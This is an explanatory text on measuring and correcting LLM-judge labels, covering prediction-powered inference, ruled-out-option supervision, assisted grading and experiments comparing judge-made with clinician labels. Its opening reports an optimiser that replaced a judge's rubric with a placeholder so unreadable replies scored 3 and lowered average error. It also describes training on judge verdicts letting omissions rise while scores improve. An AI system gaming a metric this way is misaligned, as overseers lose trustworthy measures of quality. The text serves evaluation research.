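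Tuning towards a low average error can favour a useless judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the scoring program recorded a 3 for each. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the engineers' typical score. The system therefore selected the broken prompt until a person noticed.

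A developer who uses this method should keep some human grades out of the tuning, have people grade a random sample of the items the model labelled, and record the source of every label.

### Correcting the average

If a developer only needs to know what share of answers is right, a small human sample can correct the labeller's average. The method, prediction-powered inference, adds two numbers:

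$$\text{estimated share right} = \bar{a} + \bar{d}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of the model's labels (1 for right, 0 for wrong) on the answers that only the model labelled, and $\bar{d}$ is the average of the human label minus the model's label on the answers that people also checked.

Suppose Qwen3-14B labels 10,000 answers at the error rates it had on the solar-cell questions with the key, and people check a random 500. The model marks 25.2% of the other 9,500 as right. In the 500, people find that it rejected 17 right answers and accepted 41 wrong ones. Their marks therefore differ from the model's by an average of (17 − 41) / 500 = −0.048, so the estimated share of right answers is 25.2% − 4.8% = 20.4%, which is the true share. A real sample would usually miss it slightly.

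Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the estimate is correct on average, however poor the labeller, if people check a random sample. They also show that in large samples the estimate is more precise than the correction based on the two error rates. A poor labeller can still make it very imprecise, so PPI++, the refined version in Fiedler's comparison, puts a weight on the model's labels. A weight of 0 uses only the human sample, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above.

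The table applies their formulas to the same example, with error rates from the solar-cell study. It shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points:

| Labels on the other 9,500 answers | Basic version | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (human sample only) | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the key | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B with the key | ±3.1 | ±2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B without the key | ±5.4 | ±3.5 |

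With Claude's labels added, the 500 human labels are as informative as about 6,100 human labels alone. With Qwen's labels made without the key, the basic version is worse than ignoring the model, and the best weight is only 0.08.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on the squared correlation between human and model labels. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In this example, the value is 0.97 for Claude, 0.46 for Qwen with the answer key and 0.01 for Qwen without the key. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels.

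The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores were most likely to find a nonexistent difference when agreement was "almost perfect" by many of the usual measures for numeric scores. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge produces narrow margins of error, so even a slight bias towards one model looks like a real difference.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, and the savings in practice were smaller. An answer key helps because it can make the judge far more accurate than the model it grades, as it did for Claude.

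Open-ended preferences have no answer key. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices between two replies matched people's only 68% of the time. Because some of the model's labels are more useful than others, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from the text when the model would agree with people.

None of this repairs the labels that a judge trains on. In the Qwen example, about 1,160 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the human check finds 58 of them, so about 1,100 wrong labels stay in the dataset. The correction of −4.8 points shows that Qwen accepted too many answers, but not which ones. Subtracting 0.048 from every label would turn each 1 into 0.952 and each 0 into −0.048, and a judge trained on these numbers would still learn to prefer the same wrong answers. The developer can calculate the average difference separately for long answers,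 near misses and other groups, then relabel the groups where it is large, but even a group with an average difference of zero may contain many errors that cancel out.

### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs or the nerves, and a cardiologist may be sure only that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

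The method uses multiple-choice questions with $K$ options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" reveals the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

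A model that chose the correct option has always avoided the one ruled out. A model that chose a wrong option has picked the ruled-out one with probability $1/(K-1)$. If the model's accuracy is $A$, the share $q$ of its answers that avoid the ruled-out option is therefore

$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 92% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

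Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the correct one. With $K$ options and an accuracy of $A$, the developer therefore needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many ruled-out options as correct answers to get the same precision. That is 3.6 times as many in this example, but about 65 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 22%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 nano on standard benchmarks. They used 300 labels of each kind per benchmark, or 120 for GPQA. The last column combines the correct answers with a larger set of ruled-out options, $K-1$ for each correct answer. The margins are one standard deviation:

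| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full benchmark | From correct answers | From ruled-out options | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The ruled-out options gave averages close to the full-benchmark figures, but the wide margins mean that some of that closeness was luck. It is more practical to use these options to make a small set of correct answers more precise.

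The researchers generated every "yes" and "no" from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Specialists may be unsure, and their fields may overlap. The formula also magnifies their mistakes, so an error of one percentage point in $q$ changes the estimated accuracy by 3 points with four options and by 15 points with sixteen.

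The researchers also used these scores to choose between automatically designed AI agents, and the chosen agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But they tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which favours the method somewhat.

"Yes" replies are the most useful for training a judge because each one provides a key for every answer to that question. With four options, about a quarter of the questions would get a key. A "no" labels an answer only if the model chose the ruled-out option, which happens 8% of the time in the 76% example. Any other answer could still be right or wrong.

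### Helping people to grade

A model can also help a person grade an answer that would otherwise be too difficult or slow to check. It might write a critique listing possible mistakes, or two models might debate, arguing for opposite verdicts. In the lease example, a critique could point out that the payments cover 24 months, of which only nine fall in 2023. A reviewer could check that claim without working out the whole answer. But a confident, wrong critique could persuade the reviewer to reject a right answer.

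*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users write simple rules for sorting texts into categories. The system applies the rules to the whole dataset, then selects texts on which the rules disagree or a model is unsure. A language model analyses these texts and helps the user correct labels or improve the rules. The system was at least as accurate as hand labelling, programmed rules and labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and took much less time.

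People can usually do this kind of sorting unaided, so the study is better evidence that assistance saves time than that it lets people judge harder answers. The assistance also combines several tools, so the time saved can't be credited to the language model alone.

Incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in a mammogram study cited in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026). Those suggestions were verdicts, and a critique containing a claim the reviewer can check may be safer. But the MIT experiment on anchoring is another reason not to treat more agreement between assisted reviewers as a sign of better labels.

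A developer can test a form of help, such as a critique, by randomly giving it to half of the reviewers and comparing both groups' labels with those of experts who worked without it. Results for cases where the critique is wrong should be reported separately. If critiques are right 90% of the time, and they raise accuracy by 5 percentage points when right and lower it by 40 when wrong, the overall gain is only half a point.

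### Comparing model-made and human-made labels directly

None of these methods shows how much worse a model performs when it is trained on labels from a model instead of from people. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this in medicine, where clinicians can't review everything AI writes. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week.

The main example is a note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge may pass this note, because judges in one study could barely distinguish complete notes from notes with a fact removed. If developers then train the note-writing model on the judge's verdicts, such omissions could become more common while the scores improve.

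The proposed experiment trains two models, one on labels made by a judge and the other on labels that clinicians wrote or independently settled. Everything else is the same, including the base model, the cases, the number of labels, the training method and the computing power. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want researchers to decide beforehand how large a loss would be clinically acceptable. They recommend testing any changed system on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which system they are grading.

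The same design would work for trained judges. A developer could train two copies of a small judge, one on reference-conditioned labels and the other on human labels for the same answers, then test both against new human labels. The test would have to be fairly large. If the two judges were equally accurate but only one of them was right on 8% of answers, the developer would need about 1,600 human-labelled answers for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-percentage-point loss in accuracy from using the reference-conditioned labels.

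Comparing judges trained on equal numbers of labels isolates the effect of the labels' source, but it doesn't show how best to spend a fixed budget. Model-made labels are so much cheaper that the budget for 1,000 human labels might buy 100,000 model-made ones. Training a third judge on the larger set would show which is the better use of the money.

Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed several clinical models trained on judges' scores. These models improved on benchmarks, and in two reports clinicians rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. But none of the studies ran a prospective comparison that isolated the difference between judge-made and clinician-made labels and used clinical measures independent of the training judge. The closest, ClinAlign, compared physician-revised rubrics with model-drafted ones, and tested the results only on benchmarks.

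Outside medicine, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of faithfulness to documents. A model trained on a commercial model's labels was 2.6 points less accurate than one trained on human-verified labels.
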